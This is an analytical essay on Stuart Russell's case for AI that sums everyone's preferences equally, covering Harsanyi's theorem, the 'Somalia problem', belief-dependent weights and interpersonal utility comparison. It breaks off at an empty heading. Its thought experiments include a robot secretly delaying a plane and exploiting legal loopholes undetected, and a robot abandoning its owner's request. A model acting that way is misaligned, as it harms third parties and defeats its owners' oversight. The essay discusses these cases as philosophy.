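# Stuart Russell's Proposal That Machines Weigh Everyone's Preferences Equally

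## Russell's case for machines that serve everyone

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how to keep control of very capable machines, he proposes that engineers build AI systems whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. People want different things, so a machine that acts for all of them needs some way to choose between their preferences, which is an old problem in economics and moral philosophy. Russell leans towards adding up everyone's preferences and counting each person equally, but he holds this view tentatively. He writes in chapter 7 that equal treatment "seems reasonable" for the time being (page 174), and in chapter 9 he calls it "one plausible answer" (page 219). He also admits that he hasn't read most of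 the literature on such trade-offs (page 213).

### Preferences, utilities and three principles

Russell argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. A capable enough machine with the wrong objective will pursue it anyway and resist attempts to switch it off. His alternative rests on three principles, set out on page 173 as a guide for designers. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do. Most of the safety comes from the uncertainty. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and a reason to let them switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome.

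Russell uses "preference" in a very wide sense, to mean a person's ranking of possible futures. If someone watched two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, they could say which life they would rather have, or that they don't mind. The ranking covers everything the person cares about, including other people, however far into the future. Russell grants that this is an idealisation, because nobody is born with their adult preferences and so preferences must change, but he assumes it for the sake of the argument.

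Adding up people's preferences requires numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that a person's choices under risk maximise the expected value. Suppose Alice prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and the mountains to a week at home. Let the sea be worth 1 and home 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of home, the mountains are worth 0.7. These numbers show how much she wants each option relative to the others, which a ranking alone does not. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, which matters when adding Bob's numbers to hers.

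Russell uses the word "preferences" because "values" misleads people. In ordinary speech, he writes on page 178, values are what one uses to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and he means only that. Readers who miss the difference ask him whose values he intends to install. He answers that installing values is the mistake he warns against, since they are so hard to get exactly right. He also doesn't think the danger lies in moral dilemmas because, he writes, machines could resolve most of them the wrong way without catastrophe for humanity.

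### Difference is easy, conflict is not

Russell thinks human variety is probably the easiest of the issues that arise with real human beings, although people often object that cultures and individuals differ too much for any machine to serve them all. A robot in a vegetarian household would predict what vegetarians want to eat and cook no meat there, without becoming a vegetarian itself. If the carnivores next door borrowed it for a dinner party, it would cook meat for them. In principle, a machine could hold eight billion separate models, one per person. Few of these would start from scratch, because machines can share what they learn and people have a lot in common. Russell imagines robots arriving in Berkeley with broad expectations about Americans. A robot that entered a Green Party household would raise its estimate that the family composts and takes the bus, and lower it if the family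 turned out to drive monster trucks.

This answers the question "whose values?" by turning disagreement into a prediction problem. It doesn't resolve conflict, which can arise even between people with identical tastes. If everyone wants to rule the universe, for example, nearly everyone will be disappointed. Different tastes, on the other hand, may never lead to conflict, as with the two dinner tables.

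### Why not let each machine serve its owner?

The simplest policy for a machine in a world of many people is to serve only its owner's preferences. Russell calls such a machine loyal AI, and he tests the idea on pages 215–217 with a woman named Harriet and her robot, Robbie. Harriet has a meeting with the secretary-general that conflicts with her twentieth wedding anniversary. Robbie solves the problem by arranging a "computer malfunction" that delays the secretary-general's plane.

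A loyal Robbie would never do this for a Harriet who cares about other people, because Robbie would act on that concern too. The problem arises when an owner cares about nobody else. Her robot has no reason to avoid interfering with planes or other people's bank accounts.

The natural remedy is a strict liability law, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie did, regardless of fault, much as a dog's owner must pay in most American states when the dog bites a child. Russell finds this promising at first, since Robbie would then avoid actions that get Harriet in trouble. But Harriet would get in trouble only if the harm were detected, so Robbie would delay planes in ways no one could detect. This is an example of what Russell calls the loophole principle: humans cannot write prohibitions tight enough to stop a sufficiently intelligent machine that has an incentive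 to get around them.

Even if the law stopped outright crimes, an indifferent owner's robot would still push into the supermarket queue, and would walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep the ice cream from melting. Such acts are legal, but at scale they would become intolerable, and legislatures would be passing hundreds of laws a day to close the loopholes. Russell suggests that people mostly don't exploit these loopholes, either because they understand the moral point behind the law or because they aren't clever enough to find them. A sadistic owner's robot would be even worse, because it would look for ways to hurt people and then report back so that its owner could enjoy their suffering.

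Russell concludes that it "seems difficult" to make loyal AI work unless it also takes account of other people's preferences. He does not discuss one defence of loyal AI, which is that the secretary-general would have a loyal robot too, and it would look for whoever tampered with the plane. That might make strict liability workable in some cases, but it would not help people who own no robot, or the man on the pavement, whom nobody has legally wronged.

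A larger gap in this argument is that it doesn't justify equal weights. The Harriet stories show only that strangers must count for something. A robot that gave each stranger a tenth of its owner's weight would still stop to help the person having a heart attack, and would probably not interfere with the plane.

### From consequences to an equal sum

Russell argues on page 217 that we build machines to bring about consequences, so we should build ones that bring about consequences we prefer. He is therefore a consequentialist about machines, meaning that he thinks their choices should be judged by expected results. The main rival theories in moral philosophy judge the character of acts (deontological ethics) or of the people who perform them (virtue ethics). Without any sign that machines are self-aware, Russell sees little point in building one that is virtuous or follows moral rules if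 the results are very bad for humanity.

Utilitarianism is often criticized for asking too much, because a person who must always do the most good has no life of her own. Russell writes on page 214 that human beings have individual rights that can count against a duty to help others, and that machines do not. We don't require people to die to save strangers, but we will certainly require it of robots. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the related point that a robot, unlike a human employee, "has no interests of its own". This answers the complaint for robots, but it doesn't address the rights of the people they act on.

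Russell's "plausible answer" to how a machine should evaluate consequences for several people is that it should maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, with each person's utility weighted equally. He calls a machine that does this utilitarian AI. He credits the idea to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and finds an earlier version in *Mozi*, a Chinese book named after a man who taught "inclusive care" in the fifth century BCE.

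Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants and preferences the final test of what is good for that person. He sees no need to say what people ought to want, as older utilitarians did. Bentham focused on happiness, Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones, and G. E. Moore wanted mental states of intrinsic worth, such as the contemplation of beauty. Harsanyi's principle leads to preference utilitarianism, which holds that the right act maximises the satisfaction of people's own preferences, summed over everyone affected. Russell calls this theory "roughly consistent" with his first principle. In both, the preferences come from the people concerned, and the planner only adds them up. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 also gave Russell a formal argument for adding preferences.

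Harsanyi's principle only roughly fits Russell's proposal, because Harsanyi allowed that a passing desire can contradict a person's deeper preferences and because he excluded the preferences of sadists. He also meant the principle to guide public decisions and did not expect private individuals to be so selfless. A household robot is hard to place in that division because it is a private purchase that would follow a rule made for governments.

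Russell's machines would give animals' preferences no weight of their own. In chapter 7 he calls including them "worthy of debate" but unlikely to matter much for the path of AI. Animals count through people, whose preferences already include some concern for them, and if people come to care more, machines will adapt. Russell argues on pages 174–175 that giving animals' preferences more weight than this would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he finds hard to defend. He thinks the bigger problem for animals is human short-sightedness, which a less myopic machine could help to correct. His argument is weaker than it looks, because a utilitarian Robbie also cares more about strangers than an indifferent Harriet does, and Russell counts that as an improvement. The difference is that strangers are human, and Russell's first principle already limits the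 machine to human preferences.

### Rights, rules and the charge of incoherence

Critics say a utilitarian would kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Russell replies on page 219 that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so no utilitarian would consider it. The usual response is that one secret operation by one surgeon would frighten nobody. That objection is weaker against robots, because a robot's dispositions are designed and copied into a great many machines, which makes them much more like a public policy than like one surgeon's lapse. Even so, Russell's argument protects the healthy person only as long as the insecurity outweighs the lives saved, and defenders of rights wanted firmer protection.

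He handles moral rules in a similar way. Mill observed that sailors go to sea with the almanac already calculated, and Russell adds that chess programs win more often when they use a catalogue of standard openings than when they reason out every game from scratch. A machine with finite computing power may likewise do more good by following rules. If people are unhappy that someone has broken a rule they believe in, their unhappiness also counts in the sum, though not with infinite weight.

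On page 218, Russell writes that it is "incoherent" to object to consequentialism because it would have undesirable consequences, since such consequences would only show that someone had misapplied the theory. In his example, Harriet wants to climb Everest. A crude version of her robot, Robbie, would carry her to the summit, while a well-designed one would see that she wants to do the climbing herself, check her equipment, and perhaps accept her right to risk her life.

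The claim is correct for Everest, because the objector has left something out of the total, but it doesn't answer other objections. Suppose one plan gives Alice 10 units of utility and Bob none, while another gives them 4 each. The sum favours the first plan, 10 to 8. Someone who thinks the second outcome is better rejects the sum as a measure of outcomes. She hasn't misapplied the theory, and she may well be a consequentialist herself. Russell comes close to granting this five pages later, when he discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined person who gets so much more utility from everything that maximizing the sum means giving him other people's resources. Consequentialism "by itself cannot come to the rescue", Russell writes, because the problem lies in how we measure the desirability of consequences.

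The organ case avoids the charge of incoherence for a different reason. A critic can agree that five survivors are a better result than one and still hold that the killing is wrong. This is an ordinary counterexample: the theory recommends the killing, the killing is wrong, so the theory is false. One can dispute that the killing is wrong, but the argument is coherent.

### The robot that leaves for Somalia

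Russell raises a practical difficulty with his own proposal on pages 226–227. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that it is leaving now to help them. If everyone's preferences count equally, Robbie is right. But nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and humanity would get no benefit. Russell calls this the Somalia problem and says the whole scheme depends on solving it.

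Russell tentatively suggests several repairs, which affect the theory differently. Robbie might owe Harriet some loyalty, "perhaps an amount related to the amount Harriet paid". Taken at face value, this gives up equal weights and favors people who can afford more expensive robots. Society might instead compensate Harriet for its claim on Robbie's time, which keeps the weights equal at public expense. Robots might coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie may be free to cook after all. New kinds of economic relationship might also emerge.

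Mill's comparison of moral rules to a nautical almanac suggests a utilitarian defence of the first repair, which gives the robot some loyalty to its owner. If nobody will buy robots without loyalty, a rule of limited loyalty could itself maximise the equally weighted sum of everyone's preferences. But this defence would justify only as much loyalty as it takes to sell the robot, which could be much less than Harriet expects. The complaint that utilitarianism asks too much also applies again, because Harriet has a life of her own to protect, even though Robbie does not, and she paid for the robot.

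### Plural values, and what Russell has said since

In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, argued that conceptions of the good life are too diverse to fit one universal model. Russell defended adding up everyone's preferences in a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*. He said that nobody he knows in the field wants a single set of values, and that a simple utilitarian AI "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". An action that affects only Chinese people would reflect their supposed communitarianism, and one that affects only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism. If an action affects both, Russell argued, somebody has to make trade-offs, be it an AI system, the UN, Microsoft or God.

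The last point is hard to dispute. But Gardels had called the diversity of values "incommensurate", meaning that no common scale measures them, and a sum needs a common scale. Russell's other remark in the exchange is also hard to reconcile with summing. He said that if a religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps it "every time", which puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. In a sum, capping each believer's weight does not cap the total, so enough believers would outweigh any fixed value placed on one life, whereas a right would hold however many believers there were.

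Since the book, Russell has mostly presented the question of how to weigh different people's preferences as unfinished work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists it as an open research problem. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell said his programme still had to deal with there being many humans and many machines. He also conjectured that machines built to assist people would not get in each other's way. This is so far unproved, and it is roughly what the coordination repair for the Somalia problem needs. Technical work has gone ahead on the simpler case. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to infer a person's goal from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, but the model contains only one human, so no trade-offs between people arise.

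In *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports that Russell asked at Oxford in February 2025 whether AI systems should attend to the preferences of the designer, the user, everybody, or some weighted combination. Russell was also concerned that many AI researchers make utilitarian assumptions without saying so. Cheng was paraphrasing, and the concern seems to be partly about how to infer preferences from behaviour, so this is weak evidence that Russell had changed his mind, though he was asking a question that the book had tentatively answered.

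Russell neither restates nor withdraws his case for equal weights in three 2026 accounts of his remarks, which cover other subjects. In January, according to Stellar Moments' unofficial summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he again denied proposing one set of values for machines. In February, according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026), he accused governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with humanity. In October, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview, he said perfect alignment was unattainable and called for mandatory certification of models before release.

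## What Harsanyi's theorem proves, and what changes when beliefs differ

The formal argument for adding up everyone's utilities comes from economics; the stories about Harriet's robot give no reason to do so. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proved that a rational planner who respects unanimity must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Russell calls this "a kind of proof" of the utilitarian rule (page 220).

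### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a planner, such as a government or a robot, that chooses among lotteries on their behalf. A lottery attaches a probability to each possible outcome. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, a person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is at least as good as B, replacing B with A inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone who obeys these axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Real people may not be able to compare every pair of lotteries.

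Harsanyi assumed that the planner obeys the same axioms. He also assumed the Pareto condition, which requires the planner to follow everyone's preference, or indifference, where all agree. It follows that the planner's utility function must be

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is a fixed weight, and so on. (One can add a constant, but it affects no choice.)

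The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives. Suppose outcome A gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, outcome B gives Alice 0 and Bob 1, and outcome C gives them 0.4 each. A planner who cares about the worst off might score each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse, and maximise the expected score. A and B each score 0, so a coin toss between them also has an expected score of 0. C scores 0.4, so the planner picks C. But the coin toss gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, so they both prefer it to the planner's choice.

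Some measures economists use have the same flaw. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) show in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that judging a price change by the median consumer's gain or loss violates Harsanyi's condition.

### Why the planner has to add

The proof starts from the assumption that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too. The planner's valuation can therefore depend only on people's expected utilities. A half-and-half mix of two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the planner's valuation averages in the same way. A function that averages whenever its inputs do must be a weighted sum of those inputs, plus a constant.

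Hänni (2023) proves the result by contradiction in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*. If the planner's utility function were not a weighted sum, someone could adjust the probabilities in a lottery so that the planner's expected utility changed but nobody else's did. We can show this with the planner from the example by adding an outcome D, in which Alice and Bob both get 0. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A, 40 per cent of B and 20 per cent of D gives each of them an expected utility of 0.4, the same as C. They are indifferent between the lottery and C, but the planner scores the lottery 0 and C 0.4.

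This proof uses only the indifference half of the Pareto condition. Russell describes the same version, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* attributes it to Harsanyi's 1955 paper. This half alone allows negative weights. Hänni points out that a planner whose utility is minus the sum of everyone else's would satisfy it. The planner from the example would too, as long as A, B and C are the only outcomes, because the scores 0, 0 and 0.4 equal 2 − 2U₁ − 2U₂. If the planner must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone else does, the weights are zero or more. Making them all positive requires the strong version that Greaves uses in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, under which the planner must strictly prefer one lottery to another if everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it.

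A machine built to help people should presumably satisfy the strong version, at least when their preferences are decent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, assumes only the indifference version, so that a planner may override a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent.

### Where the equal weights come from

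A planner who gave Alice a weight of 1,000 and Bob a weight of 1 would satisfy every assumption of the theorem, including strong Pareto. The weights mean little until Alice's and Bob's utilities are on one scale, because doubling all of Bob's utilities and halving his weight leaves the planner's choices unchanged.

Harsanyi argues for equal weights separately, using an impartial observer who must choose between societies without knowing which person she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If she is rational, she maximises her expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utilities. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the equally weighted sum. In the example, she expects 0.5 from outcome A and 0.4 from C, so she chooses A, although she might turn out to be Bob. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people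 behind his "veil of ignorance" would choose the society whose worst-off member does best, which here is C. Greaves notes that Rawls, unlike Harsanyi, departed from standard decision theory.

According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi thought that equal weights needed no extra ethical postulate because they follow from being rational in the observer's position. But they also depend on the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being each person. If the observer had a 90 per cent chance of being Alice, the same reasoning would give Alice 90 per cent of the weight. The equal chance expresses the moral view that nobody's position should count for more than anyone else's. One can also state that view directly as an axiom requiring the planner's ranking to stay the same when people swap places.

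This is a reasonable view of what impartiality means, and Russell presents it as one when he writes that Harsanyi thought an "impersonal" agent should use equal weights. But it is not a reason for a household robot to be impersonal. Harriet, who paid for Robbie and wants dinner, can accept the whole theorem and still ask for her preferences to get a larger weight.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem ignores fairness. Suppose a robot has one dose of a medicine that Alice and Bob both need. With equal weights, giving it to Alice scores 1, giving it to Bob scores 1, and so does tossing a coin between them. The robot may toss a coin, but it has no reason to. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both of them a chance. A planner who agrees breaks the last of the expected-utility axioms, which implies that a mixture of two equally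 good outcomes is exactly as good as either. Diamond was therefore objecting to the assumption that the planner obeys the axioms, and one can reject that assumption while accepting the axioms for individuals. The conflict is sharper if Alice would gain 1.01 from the medicine and Bob 1, because the robot must then give it to Alice and may not toss a coin.

Harsanyi (1978) maintained that the axioms are "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions", which restates the assumption that Diamond rejected. Defenders of expected utility often give a better reply, that the example describes the outcomes incompletely. If Bob resents never having had a chance, then losing a fair toss is a better outcome for him than being passed over, and the utilities should reflect the difference. Russell can use this reply because his notion of preference covers everything a person cares about,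 including how others treat them. But the reply works only if Bob cares about having had a chance. If he doesn't, and the toss is still fairer, then fairness matters apart from anyone's preferences, which Russell's first principle doesn't allow for.

### Is utility the right thing to add?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, meaning how well people's lives go, but the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent people's choices among gambles. The two measures might rank all outcomes in the same order and still differ in the sizes of the gaps between them.

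Suppose people are cautious, so each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Alice a well-being of 100 and Bob 0, while another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is higher under the first policy, 100 to 72. But the utilities are 10 and 0 under the first policy and 6 and 6 under the second, so a planner that adds utilities chooses the second, 12 to 10. This planner satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, but a classical utilitarian would say it chose the wrong policy.

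Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He thought that a planner that maximises a sum of people's utilities is acting as a utilitarian, and that refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises this. Greaves grants that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he was right to be unmoved by it. In her view, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. Earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't settle whether it was twice as good. She thinks Harsanyi supplied a way to settle this, and that the remaining dispute is about words.

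Her defence works if there is no independent fact about how much better one outcome is for someone. Sen thought we can know such facts through introspection. If he is right, the objection matters in practice, because two people who would enjoy every outcome equally could get different treatment from the planner only because one is more afraid of risk.

Russell is less exposed to this objection than Harsanyi was, because he wants machines to satisfy preferences, and utilities represent preferences by construction. But when he compares people, he also discusses utility in terms of happiness and subjective experience. The objection applies there, because a utility function that represents preferences need not measure either.

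Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences. If Alice changed her mind about something, the theorem would still require a weighted sum, but the planner could use new weights. Sen thought that a real foundation for utilitarianism should keep the weights the same when people's utilities change. A machine that serves people whose tastes change needs a result of this kind. Mongin (1994) partly met Sen's demand by proving a version of the theorem that covers many sets of preferences at once.

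### When people disagree about the facts

On pages 220–221, Russell points out the theorem's "crucial additional (and unstated)" assumption that everyone has the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for events before seeing new evidence. To show what happens without it, he has Robbie look after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain. Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. If Robbie promises the movies in case of rain and the beach in case of sun, both children are happy, because each expects to go where they want.

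Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out the general rule. They assume that several people jointly own a machine, and that each judges the machine's plan by their own beliefs. They look for plans that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan would be better for one owner, by that owner's own lights, without being worse for another. The machine must then use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that this person's prior gave to what the machine has since observed:

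new weight of person i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations)

A person's influence therefore rises or falls depending on how well their prior predicted events. If everyone has the same prior, all the weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

In their main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

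A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the cake's colour. With equal weights it always shares the cake, and it gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two thirds. A robot can carry out the bet if its weights shift. Suppose Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, then rescales the results to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for sharing, so she gets it all. This happens only when the disagreement is large. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half.

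In 2018 Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule on a small simulated grid representing a frozen lake, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The first of two owners wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. The agent set off towards goal 2. In a world without slipping, it made eight successful moves and then turned towards goal 1. The first owner had considered those eight successes certain, while the second had given them a probability of about 0.17. In a world with slipping, the agent's first move slipped. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero.

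Under this rule a weight of zero is permanent, because no later accurate prediction can raise it. A machine that started with equal weights for everyone could end up giving one person's preferences no weight because that person had been too sure of something that turned out to be false. Russell calls the formula "inegalitarian-sounding". Desai and colleagues estimated what the second owner would expect from the agent at each step of the first run, and the estimate fell sharply once the agent turned. They note that owners in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

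### Spurious unanimity

In the cake example, the bet also gives a smaller total than sharing. Alice gets 30 if the cake is red, Bob gets 30 if it is green, and the loser gets 0, so the total is 30 either way, compared with 40 from sharing. A planner that wanted the largest equally weighted sum would therefore share the cake, whatever it believed about the colour. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects to win it, and one of them will be wrong.

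Russell's example of the movies and the beach doesn't show this cost because it allows no compromise. Whichever plan Robbie announces, one child gets their way and the other doesn't, so the conditional plan loses nothing. But half a cake is worth two thirds of a whole one, so giving one person the whole cake produces less total value than splitting it.

Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Alice and Bob both prefer the bet because they want opposite things and believe opposite things. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about the facts don't deserve the same deference. On this view, the planner has no duty to follow a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting beliefs.

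In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a repair that applies the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The condition then doesn't require the planner to accept the cake bet, because Alice and Bob disagree about the colour. They proved that a planner that meets this weaker condition must still maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, using probabilities that are a weighted average of those people's probabilities. Such a planner would share the cake. It would also respond to evidence differently from Critch and Russell's robot. After seeing a red cake, a planner that had averaged the two priors evenly would trust Alice's view of the world nine times as much as Bob's, but it wouldn't change the weights it gives their utilities.

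Critch and Russell have a partial answer because they assume common knowledge, meaning that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, know that the other knows, and have no wish to change their minds any further. Without this assumption, the bet might be a mistake, because if Alice learned that Bob was 90 per cent sure of green, she might wonder what he had seen and become less sure of red. The assumption answers the charge that they agreed out of ignorance of each other's views. But it doesn't change the totals, and it would be very hard to satisfy for eight billion people, or even for two children who disagree about the weather.

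The assumption also leaves out what the machine knows. Pitis observes that the bet-settling plan is socially suboptimal when the machine is better informed than its owners. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the cake is red. Carrying out the bet would take advantage of Bob's error, but if the robot shows Bob the evidence and he believes it, he will no longer want to bet. Russell is mostly concerned with machines that will know far more than we do, so the machine will probably usually be better informed than its owners.

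The strongest reason to let the weights shift is practical. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers countries or companies that could each build a machine of their own. They may not build a shared machine if it offers them less than they expect from going alone. A rule that lets each side bet on its own predictions makes sharing more attractive to both. This is a good reason for parties who can walk away from a deal, but it doesn't apply to a planner who is supposed to be impartial and isn't bargaining with anyone.

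Russell's definition of preference seems to favour the planner who shares the cake. Under that definition, a person ranks two futures after watching a full film of each, so she has no uncertainty left about the colour of the cake. Alice's preference for the bet also depends on her guess about which future will happen. A machine could satisfy everyone's preferences in Russell's sense while relying on its own, better estimate of the facts, and it would then have no reason to change the weight it gives each person.

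## Comparing people's utilities and deciding how many people there should be

A machine that adds up everyone's utilities needs a way to compare the size of one person's utilities with another's. If its choices affect who will be born, it also needs a way to determine whose utilities to include. In *Human Compatible*, Russell counts these among the most important debates about utilitarianism for people who design such machines. Both debates have gone on for 150 years or more, and he suspects that a satisfactory resolution "may not be entirely straightforward" (page 222).

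### Pinpricks and lollipops

Suppose Alice values a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1. She will give up one lollipop, and no more, to avoid one pinprick. If she valued them at −1,000 and +1,000, she would make the same trade. Her choices show how much she minds the pinprick relative to the lollipop, but not whether she minds it more than Bob does.

Russell uses this example on page 223 to explain an objection by the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were the same for everything. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences), held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Better instruments might answer Jevons, who thought the difference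 could exist undetected, but they would not answer Arrow.

What a machine does can depend on the scale used for each person's utilities. Suppose Alice's utilities run from 0 to 100 and Bob's from 0 to 10, and a robot must choose between plans X and Y.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 4 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 |
| **Raw sum** | **11** | **7** |
| Alice, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
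| Bob, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Rescaled sum** | **0.20** | **0.34** |

A robot that adds the raw numbers picks X and one that rescales them first picks Y, though both give Alice and Bob equal weight.

### Measuring a difference or stipulating one

Russell's bluntest answer is to say "Tough luck!" and assume that everyone has the same scale, even if they don't. An endnote gives a version by the mathematician John Isbell, in which immediate death has a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life has a utility of 1. This stipulates how people's utilities compare, and one can defend it as a rule of fairness, like giving everyone one vote. But if Alice is terrified of death, the gap between death and an ordinary life takes up most of her scale, so all her other preferences count for less.

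Using the best and worst available options as endpoints causes a different problem. An option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Welfarist Control Design*. In the example above, suppose the plan that Alice values at 100 becomes unavailable and her range shrinks to 0–10. Her rescaled utilities for X and Y become 1.0 and 0.4, so X now wins by 1.1 to 0.7, although neither plan has changed. Isbell's fixed endpoints avoid this problem.

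Russell also suggests measuring dopamine levels, the activity of neurons related to pleasure and pain, and behaviour such as smiling. If Alice and Bob respond to a lollipop in almost the same way, he finds it odd to insist that their enjoyment differs by a factor of a thousand. This is a good reply to Jevons if similar brains have similar experiences. The measurements are less helpful when the responses differ, because twice the dopamine need not mean twice the enjoyment. They also miss preferences about things a person will never experience.

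Russell next suggests comparing utilities through a common currency such as time. If Alice would wait five extra minutes in an airport to avoid a pinprick and Bob would wait ten, the pinprick might be twice as bad for Bob, or he might mind waiting half as much. Russell notes that we all have roughly the same amount of time, but a minute need not matter equally to everyone, so treating it as if it did is another stipulation.

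Russell thinks machines can start with broad prior beliefs about people's utility scales and refine them by observation, perhaps combined with neuroscience. But observed choices alone won't refine them. The two versions of Alice behave identically, so her choices are equally probable under either hypothesis and give the machine no reason to favour one.

People should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but under the usual model of such mistakes, a machine can't use them to work out how much someone cares. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this model. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Multiplying Alice's utilities by 1,000 and dividing her β by 1,000 leaves every probability the same, so a machine that sees her choose consistently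 can't tell whether she cares a lot or is just careful.

### Utility monsters

Russell suspects that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful and that their scales differ "typically not by very large factors" (page 224). The similarity of human brains is evidence against a factor of a thousand, but a much smaller factor would still affect how resources are divided. Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 units of a resource. Bob's utility is the square root of his share, and Alice's is twice the square root of hers. The sum of their utilities is largest when Alice gets 80 units and Bob gets 20. If Alice's factor were ten instead of two, she would get about 99.

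Nozick's utility monster is the extreme case. Russell thinks it "probably won't do" to reply that no such person exists. He writes that humans are in a sense utility monsters to rats and bacteria, which is why public policy gives little attention to the preferences of rats and bacteria. If we accept that species have different utility scales, people may have different scales too.

The comparison with rats also makes the utility monster harder to dismiss. People who accept that their own larger utilities outweigh those of rats need some other reason to object when a monster's utilities outweigh theirs. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would remove the monster's advantage, but if rats were included, each rat's full range would count as much as a human's. Russell avoids that result only because his machines give animals' preferences no weight of their own.

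### A common unit

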